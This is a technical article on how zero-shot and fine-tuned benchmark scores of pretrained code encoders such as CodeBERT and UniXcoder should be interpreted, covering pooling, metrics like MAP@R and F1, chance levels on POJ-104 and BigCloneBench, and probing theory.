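# Zero-shot and fine-tuned scores as evidence of what pretrained code models represent

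## Code encoders, embeddings and the two ways of scoring them

A code encoder is a neural network that turns source code, or text about code, into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Programmers use encoders to find duplicated code, or to search for a function that does what an English sentence describes. Developers usually pretrain an encoder on millions of functions from public repositories, without human labels, and then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of one task.

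An encoder can be tested before or after fine-tuning, and the two scores can differ greatly. The POJ-104 benchmark tests how well a model finds programs that solve the same exercise. *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists CodeBERT, an encoder from 2020, at 2.55 out of 100 on this benchmark before fine-tuning and 82.67 after. Some newer encoders score much higher without fine-tuning. In the same paper, the text-embedding model bge-en-icl reaches 90.76. How each score was produced determines what one can infer from it about the pretrained network.

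### From tokens to one vector

An encoder first splits its input into tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of names. Most pretrained code encoders are Transformers, whose computation Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*. Each token gets a starting vector, the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. A stack of layers then updates the whole list of vectors. Layer l takes the previous layer's output, Hˡ⁻¹, and produces Hˡ = encoderˡ(Hˡ⁻¹). CodeBERT has 12 layers, and each of its token vectors holds 768 numbers.

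Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors from each token vector: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query of token *i* and the key of token *j* determines how much of *j*'s value goes into the new vector for *i*. The vector for a variable in the last line of a function can therefore carry something about the line that assigned it. In matrix form, attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V, where d is the length of a key and softmax turns a row of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. M is a mask that holds zero where one token may draw on another and minus infinity where it may not. A mask of all zeros lets each token draw on the whole input, while minus infinity above the diagonal limits each token to itself and earlier tokens. In *UniXcoder*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to work with either mask.

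The network outputs one vector per token, and programs differ in length, so comparing programs requires pooling, which combines each program's token vectors into a single embedding. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) defines the common rules: mean pooling averages the token vectors, first-token pooling keeps only the first, and last-token pooling keeps only the last. First-token pooling suits networks like CodeBERT, whose input always begins with a special token whose vector can include information from all the tokens after it. In a left-to-right network, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole program. Of the five current embedding models that *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) describes, four use last-token pooling and one uses mean pooling.

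The pooling rule can matter a lot when a network wasn't trained with it. Guo and colleagues trained UniXcoder's embeddings with mean pooling, but Li and colleagues list first-token pooling for it in their tests. A poor score may then be due as much to the pooling rule as to the token vectors.

Researchers nearly always compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which depends on the angle between the vectors and not on their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. A search engine that uses cosine similarity embeds the query, computes its cosine with the embedding of every candidate and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest. This method is attractive because it needs few network runs. As Li and colleagues point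 out, a network that reads two programs together needs N(N−1)/2 runs to compare N programs with one another, while an encoder needs N. For the 12,000 programs in the POJ-104 test set, that is about 72 million runs against 12,000.

### What pretraining optimises

Masked-token training hides part of the input and has the network restore it. Guo and colleagues' version picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask symbol and a few with random tokens, and leaves the rest of that 15% unchanged. The loss is the negative log-probability that the network assigns to the original tokens. CodeBERT's developers added a related task, in which the network predicts whether each token is the original or a substitute.

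Next-token training has the network predict each token from those before it, with the loss −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). It needs the left-to-right mask because the network could otherwise attend to the token it is predicting. Code generators such as Code Llama are trained this way, and researchers also take embeddings from them.

Contrastive training works on pairs that belong together. For item *i* in a batch, with embedding hᵢ and partner hᵢ⁺, the loss is

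−log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the partners of all items in the batch and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close competitors. The loss falls when an item lies nearer to its own partner than to the others'. Partners can come from anywhere. For UniXcoder, Guo and colleagues ran the same function through the network twice with different random units switched off, which takes no labels. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, paired each function with its documentation and used the plain inner product; switching to the cosine made no significant difference in their validation runs.

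Only the contrastive loss compares whole-program embeddings. The other two losses apply to single tokens and don't involve pooling. Developers have accordingly moved towards models made to produce embeddings. *Recall Before Rerank* (2026) describes the encoders of 2020 to 2023 as having 110 to 262 million parameters and 768-number embeddings. It also describes a family of specialised code embedders trained contrastively, and another of large code generators adapted for retrieval, with embeddings of up to 4,096 numbers.

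### The tasks and their data sets

Software engineers call two similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) quotes definitions in which Type-1 clones differ only in layout and comments, and Type-2 clones also differ in names and literal values. Type-3 clones differ by whole statements. Type-4 clones, also called semantic clones, do the same thing with dissimilar syntax. The border between Type-3 and Type-4 is vague because the usual definitions don't limit how many statements a Type-3 clone may add or drop.

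BigCloneBench is a collection of pairs of Java methods, and the task is to decide whether each pair is a clone. Its builders started from 25,000 open-source projects and chose 43 common functionalities, such as copying a file. For each functionality, they wrote a short specification and some example implementations, then ran a keyword search for methods that might contain it. Human judges marked 15,290 of the 77,933 methods found as having the functionality and 61,756 as lacking it. The judges did not review pairs. The builders automatically paired methods that share a functionality, even if it is a minor step in both, which produced about 8.9 million true pairs. Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use a smaller version from the benchmark suite *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021). It has 9,134 methods from ten functionalities, with 901,028 pairs for training and 415,416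 for testing.

POJ-104 began as a classification dataset. Mou, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing*, took student programs in C and C++ from a teaching website that runs and judges submissions, 500 for each of 104 problems. They trained a network to predict which problem a program solves. They split the programs at random, so solutions to the same problem could appear in both training and test data. Lu and colleagues turned the collection into a retrieval task, in which a model is given one program and must find the 499 others that solve the same problem. They split the data by problem, with 64 for training, 16 for validation and 24 for testing, so a fine-tuned encoder is tested on problems that were not in its fine-tuning data.

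*CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) is much larger, with 13.9 million submissions to 4,053 problems from two contest websites, AIZU and AtCoder. The submissions are in 55 programming languages and are marked to show which ones the sites accepted. Guo and colleagues took 11,744 Ruby, 15,594 Python and 23,530 Java programs from it for code-to-code search. Each program serves as a query, and the right answers are the programs in a chosen language that solve the same problem. In one of their examples, two players take turns picking numbered cards, and both play to maximise their totals. The Ruby and Python solutions give the same answer but have little text in common. The Ruby solution sorts the cards and deals them out to two running totals in a loop, while the Python solution sorts them and adds them up with alternating signs.

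CodeSearchNet is used to test text-to-code search. Husain and colleagues collected functions in six languages from GitHub and paired each with the first paragraph of its documentation, as a stand-in for a search query. They dropped pairs with documentation under three tokens, functions under three lines, test functions and near-duplicates, which left about two million pairs. They acknowledge that documentation is an imperfect substitute for a query, since the same programmer often writes it alongside the code and in the same vocabulary. Lu and colleagues made a harder Python version, AdvTest, by replacing function and variable names in the validation and test code with neutral placeholders. With the names replaced, CodeBERT's score on Python search fell from 0.869 to 0.507.

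### F1, MRR and MAP@R

F1 scores yes-or-no decisions on pairs, as in BigCloneBench. Precision P is the share of flagged pairs that are clones, recall R is the share of clone pairs that the system flags, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a test contains 10 clone pairs and the system flags 8 pairs, 6 of them correctly. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67.

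Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) suits a search with one right answer per query, as in CodeSearchNet. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its right answer, and MRR is the average over queries. If the right function comes 1st for one query, 4th for another and 10th for a third, the scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.10, and MRR is 0.45. MRR depends heavily on the number of candidates. Husain and colleagues ranked each right answer among 999 wrong ones, while in AdvTest the candidates are all 19,210 functions in the test set.

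POJ-104 has many right answers per query, so it is scored by mean average precision at R, or MAP@R, where R is the number of right answers. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) defines the score of one query as (1/R) Σ P(i), summed over the first R results. P(i) is the share of right answers among the first *i* results if result *i* is right, and zero otherwise. If R = 10 and only the 1st and 10th results are right, the score is (1 + 2/10)/10, or 12%. If only the 1st and 2nd are right, it is (1 + 1)/10, or 20%. MAP@R is the mean of these scores over all queries. On POJ-104, R is 499, so a model that finds only a few close matches scores almost zero, and a high score requires it to place nearly all the solutions to a problem close together.

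### Two scores from one encoder

The zero-shot score comes from a frozen encoder, whose weights stay as pretraining left them. The procedure is short.

1. Run every test item through the encoder and keep the token vectors of the last layer.
2. Pool them into one embedding per item.
3. Compute the cosine between the query and each candidate, or between the two members of a pair.
4. For retrieval, sort the candidates and compute MRR or MAP@R. For pairs, declare a clone wherever the cosine exceeds a threshold, and compute F1.

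Li and colleagues report F1 on BigCloneBench at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and at each encoder's best threshold, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. Finding the best threshold takes labelled pairs, which adds a little information about the task, so only the fixed threshold gives a strictly zero-shot score. Retrieval measures don't need a threshold because they depend only on the order of the candidates.

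Recent benchmarks still score models zero-shot. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) evaluates models without fine-tuning and keeps each model's default pooling. *Agent Retrieval Bench* also omits the instructions that some developers recommend putting before a query, and warns that its results do not show each model at its best. The same weights can therefore get different zero-shot scores depending on the pooling and instructions used.

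The fine-tuned score is computed in the same way, but after further training. For POJ-104, Guo and colleagues trained UniXcoder for two passes over the training problems, in batches of eight, with programs cut off at 400 tokens. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the encoder's weights slightly to lower the loss. For text-to-code search, they trained contrastively, using the other items in the batch as wrong answers. They then scored the test set using mean pooling and cosine similarity.

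In that case, training changed the weights but not the readout, the procedure that turns vectors into an answer. Cui, Gu and Shen (2024), in *Zero-Shot Code Representation Learning via Prompt Tuning*, write the decision on a pair as p(y | x₁, x₂) = g_φ(f_θ(x₁), f_θ(x₂)), where f is the encoder with weights θ and g is the readout with weights φ. Cosine similarity has no φ to train. Unlike Guo and colleagues, Shi and colleagues in one experiment kept θ frozen and trained a linear map to bring solutions of the same POJ-104 problem together. Lu and colleagues compare programs through either an inner product or a small feed-forward network, and training with the network changes both θ and φ, with φ starting from scratch. Shi and colleagues also train only part of θ by freezing the lower layers and updating the upper ones.

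The gap is the fine-tuned score minus the zero-shot score of the same encoder on the same test. If one score comes from cosine similarity and the other from a trained classifier, the gap includes the classifier's contribution as well as any change in the encoder. Even on a single test, the two scores may come from different set-ups. The 82.67 that Li and colleagues give for fine-tuned CodeBERT is the figure Guo and colleagues had published three years earlier, and Lu and colleagues had reported 84.29 before that. Differences of a point or two between laboratories hardly matter when the gap is 80 points, but they would matter in a comparison of two encoders with similar gaps.

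### What "zero-shot" means

"Zero-shot" has at least four uses in this literature. Guo and colleagues use it to mean that the encoder has had no training on the task. Cui and colleagues use it to mean that there are no labelled data in the programming language of the test. Their system, Zecoler, trains on clone detection in a common language such as Java and is then tested on clone detection in Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. This is not zero-shot in Guo and colleagues' sense, because the network has trained on labelled clones.

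In a zero-shot evaluation of a frozen encoder, the test items may have appeared in the pretraining data. The pretraining data for both CodeBERT and UniXcoder included CodeSearchNet functions, so text-to-code search on that corpus is not new material for them, even without fine-tuning. With chat models, zero-shot prompting means asking a question without worked examples. The model answers in words, and the evaluation doesn't involve comparing embeddings.

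Here a zero-shot score is the score of a frozen encoder whose embeddings are compared directly, with no training on the task being tested. The last condition is hard to apply to contrastively trained encoders, because training on pairs of functions and documentation is very nearly training on text-to-code search, even if the developers call it pretraining.

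## How large the gap is and how the scores compare with chance

Li and colleagues tested eight frozen encoders on POJ-104 and BigCloneBench and listed fine-tuned scores alongside three of them. CodeBERT and UniXcoder have about 125 million parameters each, and BGE-M3, a multilingual text-embedding model, has 560 million. CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder are code generators with 34 billion and 33 billion parameters. The other three are commercial embedding models of undisclosed size: text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-large from OpenAI, and Embedding-2 from MetaGLM. Li and colleagues used first-token pooling for CodeBERT and UniXcoder, a variant of first-token pooling for BGE-M3, and mean pooling for the two generators. The commercial models' pooling methods are unknown.

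The table shows MAP@R in per cent for POJ-104 and F1 for BigCloneBench, with the best threshold in brackets. A dash marks a fine-tuned score that Li and colleagues do not report.

| Encoder | POJ-104, frozen | POJ-104, fine-tuned | BigCloneBench, frozen, threshold 0.5 | BigCloneBench, frozen, best threshold | BigCloneBench, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 2.55 | 82.67 | 0.233 | 0.241 (0.4) | 0.941 |
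| UniXcoder | 29.9 | 90.64 | 0.164 | 0.241 (0.3) | 0.937 |
| BGE-M3 | 42.85 | 71.75 | 0.273 | 0.421 (0.6) | – |
| CodeLlama | 28.6 | – | 0.241 | 0.271 (0.8) | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 42.9 | – | 0.242 | 0.243 (0.6) | – |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 73.25 | – | 0.241 | 0.444 (0.8) | – |
| text-embedding-3-large | 71.75 | – | 0.314 | 0.452 (0.4) | – |
| Embedding-2 | 62.25 | – | 0.436 | 0.436 (0.5) | – |

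Model size explains little of the spread in the frozen scores. CodeLlama has about 270 times as many parameters as UniXcoder but scores slightly lower on POJ-104, and DeepSeek-Coder only ties with BGE-M3. The commercial models, built to produce embeddings, score 62 to 73. One of them, ada-002, scores higher frozen than BGE-M3 does after fine-tuning.

The gap on POJ-104 is 80.12 points for CodeBERT, 60.74 for UniXcoder and 28.9 for BGE-M3. But the size of this gap is limited by how far the frozen score is below 100. Fine-tuning takes CodeBERT 82% of the way from its frozen score to 100, UniXcoder 87% and BGE-M3 51%, so by this measure UniXcoder gains the most. The frozen bge-en-icl scores 90.76, so it could gain at most 9.24 points. Li and colleagues raised its score to 94.30 with what they call task alignment, which uses instructions and worked examples.

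The paper's text overstates the CodeBERT result. It reports that accuracy rose "nearly 40×" and passed 90%, but the paper's table gives a factor of about 32 and a final score of 82.67. Only UniXcoder passes 90. The factor is also a poor measure, because the frozen score is so close to zero that lowering it by half a point would raise the factor from 32 to 40. BGE-M3's fine-tuned score, 71.75, is identical to the frozen score of text-embedding-3-large. That may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error, so the BGE-M3 gap deserves less weight.

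### What a random ranking scores on POJ-104

A score of 2.55 out of 100 is low enough to suggest pure guessing, and the score that guessing would get can be calculated from the size of the test. Each query has 499 right answers among 11,999 other programs, so the chance that a randomly chosen program is right is p = 499/11,999, or 0.0416.

Suppose the order is random. Result *i* is right with probability p. If it is right, P(i) counts that result and the right ones among the *i* − 1 before it, of which there are about (i − 1)p on average, and divides by *i*. The expected contribution of result *i* is therefore

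p · [1 + (i − 1)p] / i = p² + p(1 − p)/i.

Musgrave and colleagues' definition averages this over the first R results, which gives

expected MAP@R = p² + p(1 − p) · H_R / R,

where H_R is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/R. For R = 499 the sum is about 6.79. The first term comes to 0.173% and the second to 0.054%, so a random ranking scores about 0.23%. (The derivation treats the results as independent draws. Correcting for the fact that no program appears twice changes the answer by less than a thousandth of a point.)

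Frozen CodeBERT thus scores about 11 times the chance level. A query would score 2.55% if its first 13 results were right and the rest of the top 499 were wrong. It would also score 2.55% if about 77 right answers were spread evenly through the top 499, where chance would put 21. Either way, the embeddings carry some information about which problem a program solves, but too little to be useful. Lu and colleagues list a much higher score, 55.12%, for Aroma, an older code recommendation engine. They list a slightly lower score than CodeBERT's, 1.98%, for code2vec, an earlier network that builds a program's vector from paths through its syntax tree.

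The commercial models' scores of 62 to 73 are far above what guessing could produce, but contamination may have raised them. Hugging Face's *CodeXGLUE -- Clone Detection (POJ-104)* marks the data set as "Very Likely" contaminated. If that is right, the training data of later models probably contain some of these programs.

A second test of frozen encoders gave similar results for CodeBERT. Guo and colleagues measured zero-shot code-to-code search on CodeNet programs, using either mean or first-token pooling, and found an average precision of 4.94% for CodeBERT and 20.45% for UniXcoder over nine combinations of query and candidate language. CodeBERT did much better when the query and candidates were in the same language, scoring 13.55% for Ruby, 14.39% for Python and 7.62% for Java. When the languages differed, it never scored above 3.18%, and it scored only 0.42% for Java queries against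 Python candidates. If the programs are spread fairly evenly over the problems, chance is on the order of 0.1%, so even the lowest score probably doesn't reflect a random ordering.

### Text-to-code search

Code search with English queries also shows a large gap. Shi and colleagues quote an MRR of 0.001 for CodeBERT before fine-tuning and 0.694 after, with embeddings that average the last layer's token vectors. For GraphCodeBERT, a related model whose pretraining also uses the flow of data between variables, the figures are 0.156 and 0.713.

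With one right answer among N candidates in random order, each rank is equally likely, so the expected MRR is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N, or H_N/N. The right N is a matter of inference. The two fine-tuned figures agree to within 0.001 with the averages that Guo and colleagues report for a filtered version of CodeSearchNet, in which the number of candidates runs from 4,360 for Ruby to 52,660 for PHP. On those pools, chance is 0.0021 for Ruby and 0.0002 for PHP, and the average over the six languages is 0.00065. Rounded to three decimals, that is 0.001, the score of frozen CodeBERT. (Had the test used 1,000 candidates per query, as the original CodeSearchNet evaluation did, chance would be 0.0075 and CodeBERT would fall well below it.)

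On this task, unlike POJ-104, frozen CodeBERT is indistinguishable from guessing. This is surprising because its pretraining data included CodeSearchNet functions paired with their documentation. Training on these pairs did not by itself place the embeddings of matching text and code close together. GraphCodeBERT's MRR of 0.156 is about 240 times chance. MRR does not show whether an encoder with that score ranks every right answer sixth or seventh, or ranks 15.6% of them first and the rest far down the list.

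### Answering "clone" every time

F1 has a chance level too, and it is much higher. If a system flags every pair as a clone, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of clones in the test. In Li and colleagues' results, ada-002 does exactly this at a threshold of 0.5, with recall 1.0 and precision 0.137. Several other encoders also show a precision of 0.137 when they flag nearly everything. With 13.7% clones, the constant answer scores

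F1 = 2(0.137)(1)/(0.137 + 1) = 0.274/1.137 = 0.241.

A system that flags a random share q of the pairs has recall q and precision p, the share of all pairs that are positive. Its F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q, so random guessing scores highest when it flags every pair. Flagging each pair by coin toss would score 0.215.

CodeBERT and UniXcoder also have a best frozen F1 of 0.241. Their "best thresholds" of 0.4 and 0.3 are so low that the models label almost every pair a clone, with recalls of 0.999 and 0.996. DeepSeek-Coder scores barely higher, at 0.243. A program that ignores its input would do as well, so an F1 of 0.24 is not evidence of even weak skill at finding clones.

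At a cosine threshold of 0.5, frozen UniXcoder does worse than guessing. Its precision of 0.102 and recall of 0.423 imply that it flags about 57% of all pairs as clones, including 59% of the non-clones but only 42% of the clones. Flagging a random 57% of pairs would give an F1 of 0.22, compared with UniXcoder's 0.164. Li and colleagues' use of first-token pooling may partly explain this.

An F1 score means little without the share of clones in the test, which sets the chance level. In the full BigCloneBench, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul count 8,584,153 true pairs and 279,032 false ones, so always answering "clone" scores 0.984. That is higher than any fine-tuned F1 in Li and colleagues' table, though on a different selection of pairs. Sources disagree about the share of clones even in the smaller version that most encoder papers use. In *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*,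 Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) count 1,170,336 true and 561,521 false pairs in it, which would make two thirds of the pairs clones and give the constant answer a score of about 0.81. That is hard to reconcile with the precisions of 0.137 at full recall in Li and colleagues' table. Their precision column is the better guide to their test, but comparing F1 scores between papers requires checking the share of clones first.

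### One threshold for every encoder

Li and colleagues followed earlier work in using 0.5 as their base threshold for BigCloneBench. A shared threshold favors some models over others, because encoders differ in the range of cosines they produce. For OpenAI's ada-002, 0.5 is much too low, so the model flags essentially every pair and scores 0.241. For OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-large, 0.5 is somewhat too high, so the model flags few pairs, with precision 0.670 and recall 0.205, and scores 0.314. With the same embeddings but a separate threshold for each model, 0.8 for ada-002 and 0.4 for text-embedding-3-large, the scores are nearly equal at 0.444 and 0.452.

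The choice of threshold also affects the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned scores. Li and colleagues measure the gains from fine-tuning on BigCloneBench against the zero-shot scores at a threshold of 0.5, which gives 0.708 for CodeBERT and 0.773 for UniXcoder. Measured against the scores at the best thresholds, the gains are 0.700 and 0.696, so UniXcoder no longer gains more than CodeBERT.

Tuning the threshold does not fully solve the problem, because F1 can miss weak information. When 13.7% of pairs are clones, a system that flags half of all pairs beats the constant answer only if it catches more than 56% of the clones. An encoder that placed 55% of the clones in the upper half of its cosine similarities would be better than random but would still score below 0.241 at that threshold. The search was probably also coarse, since all eight of the best thresholds are multiples of 0.1, and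 it could have missed a useful threshold between 0.9 and 1. CodeBERT's 0.241 therefore means that no threshold Li and colleagues tried beat the constant answer, but the embeddings may still contain some information about clones.

The usual threshold-free measure for pairs, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), avoids this. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen clone pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen non-clone pair. Chance is 0.5 whatever the share of clones, and a perfect ordering scores 1. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul computed the AUC for jina-code-embeddings-1.5B, a recent model trained contrastively on code. The documented data for that training includes neither benchmark, although it does include other programming-contest code.

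On BigCloneBench, the embeddings had an AUC of 0.75 on both the full set and a balanced version with equal numbers of true and false pairs. The best F1 was 0.98 on the full set and 0.73 on the balanced one, but both figures are misleading. The best threshold on the full set was zero, which amounts to labelling every pair a clone. Doing the same on the balanced set already scores 0.67, so 0.73 is a small improvement. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between predicted and true labels that is zero when every pair gets the same label. Like F1, and unlike the AUC, it differed between the sets. At the best thresholds it was 0.38 on the balanced set and 0.19 on the full set, and at a threshold of 0.5 it fell to 0.23 and 0.07.

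On POJ-104, the same frozen model reached an AUC of 1.00 to two decimals. Six other current embedding models also scored higher on POJ-104 than on BigCloneBench. A frozen encoder from 2025 can therefore separate same-problem pairs from other pairs almost perfectly, on data where frozen CodeBERT was almost useless. The lower score on BigCloneBench is partly due to its labels, since Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in its largest clone category are mislabelled.

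AUC is an easier test than MAP@R and less informative about retrieval. A POJ-104 query has 11,500 wrong candidates, and an AUC of 0.99 would still leave about 115 of them ranked ahead of the average right answer.

### What else changes between the two scores

The gap is not a clean measure of what fine-tuning does to an encoder, because the two runs differ in several other ways, including who ran them. The 0.941 that Li and colleagues give for fine-tuned CodeBERT on BigCloneBench comes from Guo and colleagues, as does the 82.67 on POJ-104. Sonnekalb and colleagues trace the BigCloneBench score further back, to the 2020 paper that introduced GraphCodeBERT. They also repeated the fine-tuning and got 94.40, so the score is sound. They point out that the standard recipe uses only about 90,000 of the 900,000 training pairs, so the gain on BigCloneBench did not require all the labels.

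The origin of UniXcoder's fine-tuned scores is less clear. Li and colleagues report 90.64 on POJ-104 and 0.937 on BigCloneBench, while Guo and colleagues had published 90.52 and 0.952. Li and colleagues presumably ran the training again. These differences are small compared with the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned scores, but the difference on BigCloneBench reverses a ranking there, since UniXcoder scores above CodeBERT by Guo and colleagues' figures and below it by Li and colleagues'.

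A more serious difference is the readout. Every frozen score in the table comes from cosine similarity. For the fine-tuned CodeBERT, Lu and colleagues use a feed-forward network on one data set and an inner product on the other, but they do not specify which goes with which. The natural pairing is the network for BigCloneBench, which is a yes-or-no task, and the inner product for POJ-104, which is a ranking task. If so, CodeBERT's rise from 0.241 to 0.941 on BigCloneBench reflects both new encoder weights and a classifier trained on labelled pairs.

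The encoder apparently processes the two programs separately, and the classifier combines the results. Sonnekalb and colleagues give the input limit as 800 tokens per pair, 400 for each program, and CodeBERT has only 512 positions, so a full pair would not fit. If the encoder had processed both programs as one sequence, attention could have compared them token by token, and the fine-tuned score would not have been evidence about single-program embeddings. With separate processing, the embeddings still have to carry the information, but the classifier can use it in ways that cosine similarity cannot, such as giving some of the 768 numbers more weight than others.

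For UniXcoder, Guo and colleagues kept cosine similarity as the readout on both data sets, so their fine-tuned scores differ from Li and colleagues' frozen ones in pooling but not in readout. Even with the same readout, training on BigCloneBench teaches the encoder a scale on which 0.5 separates clones from non-clones, which has little to do with code. The choice of threshold can greatly affect F1. Moving it alone raised ada-002's F1 from 0.241 to 0.444.

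POJ-104 gives a cleaner comparison than BigCloneBench. MAP@R depends only on the order of the candidates, so shifting or rescaling the similarity scores doesn't raise it, and neither cosine similarity nor an inner product has weights to train. Unlike cosine similarity, the inner product also depends on the lengths of the vectors, which fine-tuning can adjust, but most of CodeBERT's 80-point gain must still come from changes in the encoder's output. The published BigCloneBench scores don't show how much of the gain comes from the encoder and how much from the classifier. Measuring that would require a third run, with the encoder frozen and only the classifier trained.

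## What it means for a representation to capture a property

CodeBERT scores 2.55 on POJ-104 zero-shot and 82.67 after fine-tuning. This could mean that pretraining failed to capture what programs do, or that pretraining captured it and fine-tuning made it usable. Both could be right, because "capture" can mean at least four things. The table lists these meanings for one property, which exercise a program solves.

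| Claim | Meaning | Supporting observation | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The vectors contain information about the exercise | Some readout, however complex, predicts the exercise of new programs better than guessing | Solutions to different exercises get identical vectors |
| Extractability | A simple readout can recover the exercise | A linear probe does well on programs it was not trained on | A linear probe with plenty of labels does no better than guessing |
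| Proximity | The exercise decides which vectors lie close together | Cosine similarity ranks solutions to the same exercise first | The cosine ranking is close to random |
| Adaptability | A little further training brings the exercise out | The encoder needs far fewer labels than the same network started from random weights | The encoder needs about as many labels as that network |

A linear probe can extract a property from a representation even when programs that share the property are not close together. Suppose an encoder turns each program into two numbers, (10a, b), where a is 1 for programs that use loops and −1 for programs that use recursion, and b is 1 for sorting and −1 for searching. The sign of the second number gives the task, so a linear probe would identify it without error. But a looping sort and a looping search have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98, while a looping sort and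 a recursive sort have a cosine of −0.98. Ranking programs by cosine similarity to the looping sort would therefore put the looping search ahead of the recursive sort.

Trained networks can behave in a similar way. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of bits to report two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on held-out strings. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also compared networks by the distances among their internal vectors. Two networks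 that computed the same kind of hard feature could be less similar by this measure than either was to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

These tasks show that a near-random cosine ranking doesn't settle whether a property can be extracted from the vectors. Because the tasks are artificial, they don't show that CodeBERT's vectors have the same structure.

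High probe accuracy is equally weak evidence for proximity. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a speech network and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They point out that these figures do not show which feature shapes the vectors more. To measure that, they instead reconstruct the vectors from a list of known features, drop one feature, and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. The same test could compare the exercise's influence on code embeddings with that of, say, program length and variable names.

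### The argument that presence comes for free

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that an encoder's output can never contain more information about a property than its input does, and almost never contains less. Almost every encoder would therefore meet what looks like the minimum requirement for a good one, that it preserve this information. Let S be the source text, R the representation that the encoder f computes from it, and T the property. The argument has four steps.

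1. The amount that R encodes about T is their mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). H(T) is the entropy of T, or the uncertainty about it, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known.
2. The encoder computes R from S and draws on nothing else about the particular text. By the data-processing inequality, computing on data cannot add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. Different texts get different representations. A function f⁻¹ therefore exists that turns each representation back into its text.
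4. The data-processing inequality applies to f⁻¹ as well, so I(T; S) = I(T; f⁻¹(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

Steps 2 and 4 give I(T; R) = I(T; S), which means the representation holds exactly as much information about the property as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues state this for the token vectors of BERT, a text encoder, but the reasoning applies to any embedding that satisfies step 3. The text of a correct program determines which exercise the program solves. If step 3 holds, the embedding also determines the exercise, even if the encoder scores 2.55.

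Pimentel and colleagues call the uniqueness assumption in step 3 mild because there are only countably many texts but uncountably many possible vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of it for left-to-right Transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore give them different vectors with probability one, and the researchers prove that gradient descent preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two texts with the same vector.

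The exceptions mostly come from engineering choices. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but some with 4-bit rounding. The proof does not cover mean pooling. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) reports no identical pairs in a sample of mean-pooled embeddings of DNA sequences, but notes that a finite check cannot establish uniqueness. For code, truncation is another exception. When programs are cut off at 400 tokens, as in Guo and colleagues' work on POJ-104, two programs that differ only after that point get the same embedding.

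The proof holds for random weights, so the presence of information in a representation seems even less like a result of pretraining. An untrained left-to-right network already gives different programs different vectors, so the vectors hold all the information in the programs' text.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, because any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They disagree with researchers who prefer simple probes or who check probes against control tasks with random labels. But their own measurements depended on more than whether the information was present. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever its context. In theory, BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, because the word can be recovered from them.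 Yet for Turkish, the estimate for BERT was lower by 4.2% of the total entropy of the labels. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set. They end by recommending that researchers study ease of extraction, which they do not define.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but reject step 1. If an encoder gave every sentence its own whole number, those numbers would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, yet they would be nearly useless for predicting it. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. This seems right. The derivation is sound, but mutual information doesn't distinguish a good encoder from one that only numbers sentences.

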